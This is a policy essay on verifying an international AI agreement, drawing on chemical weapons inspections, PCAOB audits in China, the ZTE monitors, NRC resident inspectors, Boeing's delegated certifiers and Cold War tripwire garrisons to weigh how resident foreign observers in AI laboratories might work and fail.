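Member states pay for all this, sometimes late. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million ($91 million), largely because the United States had not paid its dues, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). Its director-general had ordered a suspension of planned operations from December 1 unless the money arrived, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026). The United States is also behind on payments to other international bodies, so outsiders can infer little about American chemical plants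 from the arrears. But a large contributor could withhold its dues to reduce the number of inspectors at its sites without expelling anyone.

### One inspection, from notice to report

When the OPCW picks a British Schedule 2 plant to inspect, it notifies the government at least 48 hours ahead, and an official immediately phones the company. Two to four inspectors fly in on United Nations passports, with their equipment in sealed bags. British officials open the bags at the airport and check the contents against an approved list. They then escort the inspectors to the plant, which the team must reach within 12 hours of landing.

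The inspectors arrive knowing little or nothing about how the plant works, because its declaration does not cover that. The company begins with a briefing of up to three hours, and usually a tour. After agreeing a plan, the inspectors look round the production lines, control rooms, warehouses, laboratories and waste treatment. They also visit the first-aid room, where the stock of medicines may suggest what the staff are handling. Company employees operate all the equipment and, while the inspectors watch, take any samples. The inspectors then test the samples for listed chemicals that the company has not declared. Sampling is occasional, but one of the three British industrial inspections in 2025 included it.

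The inspectors' central check is a mass balance, which they do at a desk. If a plant began the year with 5 tonnes of a chemical, made 40, used 30, sold 8 and lost 1 as waste, it should have 6 tonnes left. If the inspectors find 4, they need to know where the other 2 went. They go through production records, invoices and delivery notes covering three years.

A company can protect unrelated secrets through managed access. It may cover equipment, log off computers, limit how many inspectors enter a room, or let them choose a few documents at random instead of reading everything. The UK National Authority advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine concealment makes inspectors suspicious, and a company that hides something must still prove compliance another way.

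The inspectors draft a report within 24 hours of finishing. The company may suggest corrections and ask them to remove sensitive business information. Before the inspectors leave, British officials check that they have erased their hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent. A final report normally follows in about two weeks.

The inspectors' report can record three grades of problem. Small errors, such as an outdated company name, only need correcting in the next declaration. An undeclared plant or badly wrong figures require further action by the government. The most serious grade is an "uncertainty", meaning the inspectors could not confirm that no chemicals had gone to weapons, because records were missing or the company had not given enough access. Every member state learns of an uncertainty, so a company that shuts inspectors out of a building triggers a formal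 warning within days, though other governments would still have to decide what it meant. In Britain, the company could also face prosecution.

### American companies and American law

The US Constitution protects companies as well as people against unreasonable searches, so the Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 with conditions. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government must obtain an administrative warrant from a judge. For a challenge inspection, which follows an accusation by another state, it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Requiring probable cause would be a serious obstacle for an AI agreement, because a foreign government that suspected an American laboratory might have only secret intelligence as evidence and would be unlikely to share it with an American court.

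The Senate also insisted that no sample collected in the United States go to a laboratory abroad. Inspectors can use their own instruments at the plant, but only American laboratories can do further analysis. AI companies would probably demand that inspectors likewise analyse code and model weights on the premises and take away only the results.

In 1998 Congress gave the president power to refuse any inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention that might threaten national security. The treaty contains no such exception, and arms-control specialists objected that other governments could claim the same right. No president is publicly known to have used this power. A similar exception in an AI agreement could easily cover every inspection, since a government may regard everything in a frontier laboratory as important to national security.

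The 1998 law also exempts confidential business information from public-records requests, and officials who disclose it face up to five years in prison. A company can sue the US government for harm that the foreign inspectors do. The law bars staff of the environmental and workplace-safety regulators from the visits, so that a check for nerve gas does not lead to fines for unrelated violations. An AI company might similarly want copyright lawyers excluded before it let anyone read its training data.

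The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security leads and hosts the inspections and escorts the inspectors, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. The same bureau controls exports of AI chips, so the United States already has an office with experience of both jobs. Foreign inspectors did not enter American commercial plants until 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, because the law and the detailed rules were late.

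The American chemical industry supported the treaty despite the risk to its secrets. Its main trade association had taken part in the preparations. The industry also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because member countries had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members three years after the treaty took effect. The association estimated that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports.

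### Rejecting inspectors and avoiding accusations

A host can keep out particular inspectors without refusing inspection. The OPCW sends its members the names of its inspectors, and each state has 30 days to reject anyone on the list. A state can also object later, but once it has notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. Rejecting a few people does little damage because the OPCW has about 100 inspectors. But if the observers in an AI laboratory all came from one rival state, the host could use the same right to reject every candidate.

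The treaty's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which can take place at any site in a member state, declared or not. Under the American rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an inspection requires only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country and can last up to 84 hours. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. MIRI's draft AI treaty instead requires its council to agree unanimously before a challenge inspection can go ahead.

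Even so, the host may keep the inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they land while the two sides negotiate access. Including the 12 hours' notice, the host has five days to remove evidence. It is difficult to clear every trace of a chemical from pipes and soil in that time, but an AI laboratory can delete a model in minutes.

The UK National Authority's guide, which the government has updated since 2016, confirms that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A request is an open accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and may face a challenge in return. In March 2026 the OPCW's head called reports of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war a serious concern, but said he had no authority to act on his own initiative and had received no sufficiently substantiated request. A resident observer avoids this problem because they can look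 without anyone first accusing the host.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, short visits to declared laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. Hosts would have had considerable power to limit what visitors saw. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no redrafting could save it, and the negotiations collapsed.

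Washington had two main objections. It thought the visits would not catch a determined cheat, because a small weapons programme can use the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory and remove the evidence quickly. It also thought the visits would expose American biodefence work and the secrets of drug companies, which had lobbied against routine visits. Together, these objections describe the worst case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, in which access exposes too much unrelated information without revealing enough about compliance.

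Supporters replied that managed access already protected chemical companies and would work for biology too. But biological secrets are easier to steal, because a competitor can grow a full production stock from a few cells of a microbe that a company has spent years improving, while a few grams of an industrial chemical are worth little to it. Model weights carry the same risk. The draft also lacked a trade ban like the one on Schedule 2 chemicals, so American drug companies had little to lose if it failed.

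### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a regulator in Washington, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers, which hold the evidence behind each audit. For more than a decade China refused to let them do this freely, partly because the papers might contain state secrets.

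In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk of a ban. In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and question anyone involved. The Chinese regulator said its own officials would pass on the papers and take part in the interviews.

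More than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong practice. In seven of the eight, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. This is a good sign that the access was real, since a host staging the inspection would probably have shown them better work. In December 2022 the board declared that it had full access. Fees from companies listed in the United States pay for the board's work, so neither the Chinese government nor the audit firms could cut off its funding.

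Because of the law, China had a clear idea of the penalty for obstruction before the inspectors arrived. The penalty was credible because Washington could impose it alone and with fairly little harm to itself. But a delay of two or three years is reasonable only when the worst outcome is a false set of accounts. The inspectors were also reading records of completed audits, which could not give anyone a sudden advantage.

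### The monitors at ZTE

ZTE came under inspection as punishment for illegally sending American equipment to Iran. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and to pay penalties of up to $1.19 billion. To hide the evidence, a team of ZTE employees had removed the Iranian transactions from the company's databases before accountants working for its own lawyers examined them, and the team's emails were automatically deleted every night.

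A federal judge in Texas put ZTE on probation and appointed James Stanton, a Dallas lawyer, as its monitor, at ZTE's expense. About a year later, the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied again. The company had said it was disciplining 35 employees for their part in the scheme, but it had neither reprimanded them nor cut their bonuses. This emerged only when the department asked for proof, although the monitor was already in place. He may have had no reason to check bonuses, but a host can lie about small matters without its monitor noticing.

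In April 2018 the department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE could not make its products without American chips, and within a month it had stopped its main operations. President Trump intervened after Xi appealed to him. Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. It also agreed to admit and pay for a team of compliance coordinators for ten years. The department chose the coordinators, who answered to it and were to watch ZTE's compliance "on a real-time basis". The judge later extended the monitor's term by two years to March 2022.

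Of all these inspectors, the ZTE coordinators came closest to resident observers. Their funding suggests that a company can pay for its own overseers if somebody else chooses them and can dismiss them. The coordinators could also count on a quick and severe response to obstruction, since ZTE would be under a suspended ban for the whole ten years.

But the stronger state inspected the weaker one's company. A follower would need comparable leverage over the leader. The Netherlands and Taiwan make machines and chips that American AI companies cannot easily replace, and in principle they could sell only to countries that admit inspectors, much as the chemical treaty's members do with Schedule 2 chemicals. But both depend on American protection, so they are unlikely to try. China has more leverage through its rare-earth metals, which many electronic products require.

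### Would the chemical model work for AI?

AI has one great advantage over chemistry for inspection, because it has few important sites. The OPCW spreads about 100 inspectors over thousands of plants. Keeping one inspector on duty at all hours takes about five employees, allowing for sleep, weekends and holidays. The same 100 people could therefore keep two inspectors on duty around the clock at each of ten AI laboratories.

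Declarations would also transfer fairly well. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers an inventory of all the chips and other hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. She rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand it. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting by companies as medium. The chemical treaty suggests a partial solution to the lack of international power, since national offices collect its declarations under national law.

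Inspectors could do a version of the mass balance for computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records should account for all of them as training, customer use, maintenance or idle time. The method does not work for model weights, because a company can copy a model and still have the original.

Deciding what to look for is the harder problem. A chemical inspector can test a sample for sarin, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same AI chips may be used to train both medical models and cyberweapons.

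The chemical treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone means to use as a weapon, even if it is not on the treaty's schedules, which serve mainly to direct inspections. The OPCW's head relied on this wider rule in March 2026, after five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of epibatidine, a frog toxin that is on none of the schedules. An AI agreement could likewise ban a purpose and use the size of training runs to decide where to inspect. But the wider rule is easiest to apply after someone has been poisoned, and an AI agreement would have to work before any harm occurred.

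The lists would also go out of date. Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, but that family of chemicals was not added to the schedules until June 2020, 27 months later. It was the first change ever made to the schedules. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an AI list that took as long to amend would always be at least one cycle behind.

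### Who would take the job

Inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, by the same authors' estimate, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Even the lowest engineering salary in that range is almost four times the highest inspector's salary. An AI inspector could therefore multiply their income by joining the company they inspect, a temptation that chemists who inspect factories seldom face.

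Governments could pay inspectors the market rate. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, more than the OPCW's budget but little compared with what one frontier company spends on chips. Governments might still struggle to explain why they paid an inspector several times as much as a minister.

The OPCW also limits its staff to about seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. If 100 inspectors each stayed for seven years, about 14 would leave every year. Departing chemical inspectors take mostly experience with them, but an AI inspector might remember a company's best training methods, which would give competitors good reason to hire that inspector. Banning inspectors from working for AI companies for a few years after they leave would protect the secrets but make recruitment even harder.

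### What a resident would add

Inspectors who only visit can miss almost everything that happens between visits. Suppose a forbidden project takes 30 days and a site receives the maximum of two Schedule 2 inspections a year, each lasting four days, at random times. The chance that at least one inspection overlaps with the project is about 18%. At the usual British rate of one visit every three or four years, the chance falls to about 3%. Two days' notice would reduce it further, because the host could pause the work.

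Chemical inspectors can keep their visits so short because past activity leaves evidence in stocks, pipes and invoices. Logs could do the same for AI if the host had no way to alter them. Without such logs, an observer has to be present, because evidence can disappear before inspectors arrive. In August 2025, Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to keep them in place. It had staff in Damascus from October, but poor security delayed a visit to the base until January 27, 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on December 24 and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard, where inspectors found parts that might have come from them. This may have been a mistake rather than deliberate concealment, since the new Syrian government had been cooperating,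 but an observer living at the base would have seen the cylinders leave.

A resident would also know the site well enough to notice changes. After six months in a laboratory, a resident would know if a team had stopped coming to lunch, whereas visiting inspectors spend their first hours learning where things are from the people they are checking. If the host shut a resident out, the resident's government would know the same day. A company visited only every three years could stop cooperating the week after a visit without anybody noticing.

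However, a resident observer makes managed access much harder. A company can log off its computers and cover a few screens for 24 hours, but its engineers cannot work that way for a year. It would have to move either its secrets or the observer to another part of the building, and an observer kept behind a partition would lose much of the advantage of living there.

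## Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants and company-paid certifiers at Boeing

An inspector who spends years beside the same engineers gets to know the site well, but may also start to see it as they do. The longest test of this has been at American nuclear power plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors since 1978. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a cheaper approach and let Boeing's own employees approve much of the company's work on the agency's behalf.

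### Why the NRC moved its inspectors in

Before 1978, NRC inspectors travelled from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at plant sites, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by the congressional auditor GAO. At that rate, an inspector responsible for four plants would have spent about 16 days a year at each. NRC staff told the commissioners that such short visits forced inspectors to put considerable trust in the companies' records.

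The commissioners adopted resident inspection in 1977, after a two-year trial that began in 1974, and sent out the first 20 resident inspectors in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating plant site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

The NRC now has about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) assigns two to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Residents read the control room's logbooks, watch tests and repairs, walk around the plant and check that the company has fixed earlier problems. Employees can also bring safety concerns to them.

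Federal rules, which FindLaw reproduces, give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to what regular employees have. The company must provide a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear the inspectors, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

Resident inspectors mostly work weekdays, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk watched the plant around the clock. The NRC asks for at least 50 hours of inspection a year at nights, weekends and holidays, which is less than 1% of those hours. Residents also see only small samples of the plant's work, which they choose for importance to safety rather than at random. This makes sense when the owner wants the plant to run safely. But a host with something to hide could predict what the inspectors would check and put the forbidden work elsewhere, so observers in an AI laboratory would need some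 random checks too.

### Friends, neighbours and years at one plant

The NRC wants its inspectors to be free of both "partiality and antagonism" towards the company, according to its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*. By that standard, an inspector who has come to dislike the managers has lost objectivity, as has one who socializes with them.

The rules in the NRC's *Conduct of Employees* (2025) recognize that resident inspectors live in the same towns as the people they inspect. Inspectors may join a coffee club, take part in local sports, and eat in the plant's cafeteria if they pay the usual prices. They should not attend company parties except in an official role, and should consult their managers before becoming friends with a company employee. They may buy a house from a plant worker at the market price, but not from the company.

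Managers must watch each inspector at work once a year where practical, and residents must spend at least a week a year inspecting another plant. Managers also ask the company what it thinks of the inspectors. Asking can expose a bully, but it also lets the company complain about an inspector who finds more problems than it would like.

For many years the NRC also reassigned residents after five years. Its staff believed this limit had helped preserve objectivity, but they were already planning to try a seven-year limit (NRC, 1997). In September 2025 the commissioners raised the maximum to ten years, citing "continued difficulty" in filling the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, supported the change because compulsory moves made it hard to recruit and keep inspectors.

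Longer stays probably add little knowledge. If a new resident needs a year to learn a plant, residents spend 14% of their time learning under a seven-year limit and 10% under a ten-year limit. The longer limit mainly helps recruitment, and how much it reduces objectivity is unknown. The commissioners asked staff to study how the change affected recruitment and retention, but their decision did not include a study of objectivity. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had also found the agency's guidance inconsistent, because in 2024 the agency kept the seven-year limit while introducing a process for waiving it.

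The NRC made a larger change on March 25, 2026. Together with steps from 2025 and proposals for security inspections, it cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant keeps its two residents, but inspectors will do more work remotely and document fewer minor problems. The NRC dropped five of the residents' 13 inspection procedures and moved their most important parts into other procedures, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains.

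The NRC argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that the dropped procedures rarely found anything. Dropping them is a reasonable way to save money, but a check that finds little may still deter carelessness. The NRC also learned in 2002 that a good record can be misleading.

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant in Ohio that the NRC considered well run. In March 2002, workers repairing cracks there found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked out through the cracks and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

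The residents had seen several signs of trouble. Filters in the radiation monitors had clogged with rust so quickly that staff sometimes changed them every other day instead of monthly. Boric acid had coated the air coolers. In April 2000 the company wrote a report on deposits on the lid, with photographs of them running down in rust-coloured streaks. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2003 that a resident had seen this report but had not recognised its importance or told regional managers about it.

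The deposits had a plausible, less worrying explanation. Similar plants often had small leaks of boric acid, and the company blamed leaking joints above the lid. Congressional auditors concluded in 2004 that the inspectors had too little training in this kind of corrosion to doubt this explanation. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had also misled the NRC with false statements about earlier inspections of the lid, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

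The residents' superiors made the most controversial decision. In 2001, after other plants had found similar cracks, the NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their lids by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the agency let the plant run until February 16, 2002. The inspector general concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to limit the company's costs, and that it seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The NRC's chairman disputed the findings.

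Replacing the residents more often would not have changed that decision. A government warned by its observers in an AI laboratory might make the same mistake, because acting on the warning could start a conflict and waiting for proof would always seem more responsible.

Davis-Besse also shows the value of keeping a record of small problems. Since 2005 the NRC has told inspectors to leave the tracking of minor findings to the company, though they may include such findings in a twice-yearly review. This keeps them from overloading a plant with trivial complaints. But if the company has the wrong explanation for each small problem, its list will not reveal the pattern. An observer in an AI laboratory would do better to keep a private list of unexplained jobs, closed rooms and cancelled meetings.

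### Boeing's own certifiers

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking. These employees once answered directly to the FAA, but under a system the agency created in 2005, Boeing selected and managed them. By the late 2010s about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

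Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. A committee of the House of Representatives investigated and published its final report in September 2020.

The committee found that Boeing had withheld important information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they told the agency. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an extension of an existing system, because a new system might require more certification work and pilot training. An employee who represented the FAA agreed.

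The report also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Their pay and promotion depended on Boeing, which was racing to catch up with Airbus.

A separate panel, which the FAA had invited to review the certification, also found signs of undue pressure and concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly. The panel included officials from nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's. Chinese officials have therefore already helped review how the United States oversees one of its most important companies, but only after two crashes had given every country that flew the aircraft a reason to ask about its certification.

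In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and banned companies from interfering with their work. Boeing also changed its reporting lines. But in February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings.

On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of another MAX, operated by Alaska Airlines, in flight. Boeing's workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and nobody had recorded the work. The FAA had been issuing the MAX's final airworthiness certificates itself since 2019, so delegation does not explain this failure. Its inspectors could not see behind the cabin wall, where the bolts were missing, and had no record that would have prompted them to check.

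The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to the factory floor. Its head, Michael Whitaker, told the Senate that June that the agency had been "too hands-off" and relied too much on auditing paperwork. NRC staff had made much the same argument for resident inspectors in the 1970s.

The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing despite all this. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years. That September it also began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft again, with the company and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The agency could then compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's employees.

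### How overseers come to side with their hosts

There is little evidence that friendship corrupts inspection, though the NRC's rules deal with it at length. The inquiries into Davis-Besse blamed training, communication and the agency's concern about costs, and the friendships and marriages at Votkinsk did no visible harm. Some of the best evidence that it does corrupt inspection comes from factories that supply global brands, where Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before.

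Money and career prospects have a clearer effect. In Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment with the auditors who check factories for pollution. The factories normally chose and paid these auditors, who reported that only 7% of smoke readings broke the legal limit, when the true figure was 59%. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories polluted less. A future employer can have a similar influence. Studies show that American patent examiners grant more patents to the firms that later hire them.

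Dependence on the host for information is harder to remove, and both American cases are strong evidence of it. NRC residents have a secure government salary and access to the whole plant, but at Davis-Besse they still relied on the company to explain what the deposits were. The FAA relied on Boeing to describe MCAS. An independent measurement, such as an inspection of the bare metal or a simulator test that the FAA ran itself, might have helped, whereas a ban on friendships or a limit on years of service would not have.

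An honest, well-informed overseer can also share the host's assumptions. When everyone at a plant treats boric acid as a nuisance, a resident who sees it every week may do so too. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose examiners worked inside the largest banks, asked the finance professor David Beim why it had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. One person told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." This evidence is mostly interviews, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but it suggests that a limit of seven or ten years comes far too late to prevent it. The NRC's requirement that residents spend a week at another plant is a better remedy, because they see again what is normal elsewhere.

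Resident inspectors should at least notice changes that a visitor would miss. Those at Davis-Besse could have known that a clogged filter used to last a month, but they failed to use this advantage. The case therefore supports better training at least as much as it supports more distance between inspectors and the plant.

### A foreigner in the same office

Foreign experts already visit American reactors. The IAEA sends teams from its member states to review safety at plants that invite them. To encourage these invitations, the NRC makes a one-time reduction in its own inspections of overlapping subjects, by 25% in seven procedures and 50% in three others. A government could similarly relax some of its domestic checks for an AI company that accepted foreign observers.

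A resident observer from a rival state would be in a very different position from either kind of American overseer.

| | NRC resident | Boeing employee with FAA authority | Foreign observer in an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by | The NRC | Boeing | A foreign state or international body |
| Likely next job | NRC, or the nuclear industry | Boeing | Home government |
| Main source of information | The plant, plus direct observation | Colleagues at Boeing | Whatever the host agrees to show |
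| Response to a breach | The NRC can fine or close the plant | The employee can withhold approval | The home government can retaliate |

The foreign observer would depend least on the host's money. A Chinese official at an American laboratory could hardly expect to work there afterwards, and the official's salary and promotion would depend on Beijing. But that could distort the reports too, because an ambitious observer would have a reason to find violations if Beijing wanted an excuse to leave the agreement, and to overlook them if it wanted good relations. The NRC's concern about antagonism as well as partiality would therefore be especially relevant.

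Unlike a power company, the host's intelligence service might try to recruit the observer, exploit a debt or an affair, or threaten a relative living in the host country. A recruited observer would be worse than none, because the home government would keep trusting the observer's reassuring reports. Two observers who report separately would help, but only if the host had not recruited both.

The greater danger is probably that observers would learn too little, because this could happen without anyone committing a crime. The host could tell employees to be polite and say nothing of substance, and few employees would socialize with a rival's official. The NRC's rules on free access, private offices and unannounced visits would be a good model for an agreement. But they would let a possible spy move freely through the building and use an office where the host could not listen in, so the host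 would accept them only if it had already decided to give up its secrets.

Changing observers often would make recruitment harder and let more people learn the host's secrets. Over ten years, filling two posts takes two people with ten-year tours, four with five-year tours and 20 with one-year tours. An AI laboratory would probably prefer long tours so that fewer people learn its secrets, while a suspicious home government would prefer short ones so that more people do.

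### Proposals to supervise AI companies

Some researchers want the American government to watch its own AI companies as closely as it watches banks. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would require companies to accept supervision before training models above a set amount of computing power. Officials could then read internal documents, question employees at any level and sit in on meetings. They would begin by spreading good safety practices among companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

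Wills argues that this suits AI because nobody yet knows which fixed rules to write. Supervisors could learn as the technology changed and could detect unannounced models that a company was using internally. He accepts that supervisors might become too deferential, particularly when companies pay much better and know much more, but does not think this outweighs the benefits.

He cites aviation safety as a field with well-established supervision. The 737 MAX makes that example less encouraging, because the FAA had wide legal powers but let Boeing's employees do much of the work. An AI supervisor that could not hire enough experts would also be tempted to delegate, and might ask a company's own safety team, or its AI models, to certify the company.

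The number of staff needed is manageable, however. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banks, or 120 to 160 in all. Teams of 20 for five leading AI companies would require only 100 people. Bank supervisors have also developed remedies for capture, such as moving staff between banks at least every five years, making them wait before they take a job at a bank they supervised, and comparing how several banks handle the same problem. Comparison would be particularly useful for AI, because a supervisor who had seen five laboratories would be less likely to mistake one company's habits for normal practice.

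These supervisors might not need to be based on site. British bank supervisors work mostly from their own offices, because banks can send them records of nearly everything they need. Most of the evidence in an AI company is also digital, but a foreign observer would still have to come to the building, because no company would send its code and training records to Beijing.

Domestic supervision could also make foreign observers more useful. An American supervisor could legally demand documents that a company would refuse to show a Chinese official, and the official could check that the supervisor had asked for the right ones. But Wills's supervisors would be there to protect the public from accidents and dangerous products, while China would send its observer to detect a breakout. The supervisors might approve a powerful new model because the company had handled it safely, and China might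 consider the same model a breakout.

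## Small garrisons and hostages as guarantees

American supervisors could fine an AI company or delay a release, but a foreign observer who saw a breakout coming could only report it. The report would deter the host only if a breach brought serious consequences from outside the laboratory. In the past, states tried to ensure such consequences by stationing a few soldiers where an attacker would have to kill them, or by handing over hostages they could not bear to lose.

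### The garrison in Berlin

During the Cold War, the United States, Britain and France kept up to 12,000 troops in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. The Soviet army could easily have overrun them. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that the troops protected the city anyway, because they could die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there". A president who might find a loophole in a treaty could hardly ignore thousands of dead Americans.

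A tripwire like this works only if the attacker cannot get what it wants without harming the soldiers. The country that sent them must also care enough to want a response, and its leaders must find it hard not to respond, even if doing so could mean nuclear war.

Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that an attack on a small garrison reliably provokes its government to respond. They add that a fast attacker may win before help arrives and then dig in, becoming so hard to dislodge that even an angry government gives up.

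They also question whether the garrison saved Berlin. Archives opened since the 1960s indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade the city. Soviet and East German officials discussed how to stop refugees leaving and whether to close the access routes. They did not discuss an invasion, even as a contingency. This shows that the garrison did not stop a planned attack, but it is weaker evidence that the garrison had no effect, because governments seldom plan attacks they have already dismissed as too dangerous.

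The behaviour of American leaders in the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961 is harder to reconcile with Schelling's account. Reiter (2025), in *Tripwire Force Deployments*, finds that when they saw that soldiers' deaths might drag them into a war, they took steps to make such deaths less likely. They wanted to keep their choices open, which a tripwire is supposed to prevent.

### Korea in 1949 and 1950

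In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said there were up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans put the number of American troops at between 500 and 2,400.

Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea in April 1950, after Kim assured him that it would be over within days. He wanted a quick victory so that the Americans would not have time "to come to their senses". The few hundred Americans already in South Korea did not deter him. North Korea attacked on June 25. Stalin had misjudged the danger of American intervention, which came within days.

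Reiter and Poast do not claim that the troop cuts were enough to cause the war. A rival explanation is that Stalin was encouraged by a January 1950 speech in which Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, seemed to leave South Korea outside America's defences. They reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen", and that Stalin kept worrying about American intervention. But between Stalin's two decisions, the Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists won China's civil war, so comparing the decisions cannot isolate the effect of the troops.

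Statistical studies cover more cases but disagree about where troops should be. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020) finds the clearest deterrent effect from heavy ground forces stationed near the threatened ally. Light ground forces inside the ally's borders were associated with more military disputes, though not more wars, and this result depends heavily on Japan. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) concludes that deterrence improves as the share of American capabilities on an ally's territory rises, but worsens as the share nearby rises. Neither result suggests that a token force is enough to deter an attack.

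### Whether deaths create a demand for war

Attacks on American forces have sometimes had little effect. Reiter and Poast note that German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941, killing 126 people, but President Roosevelt did not order retaliation. After deadly attacks on American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew.

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the idea with survey experiments. In the first, described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), they showed 1,200 online participants five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They varied 15 details at random and measured how each changed support for American intervention.

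| Change in the scenario | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of US troops in the victim's country, instead of none | +3 |
| A few thousand US troops, instead of none | +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | +5 |
| Success unlikely, instead of almost certain | −15 |
| Over 10,000 US casualties expected, instead of several hundred | −17 |

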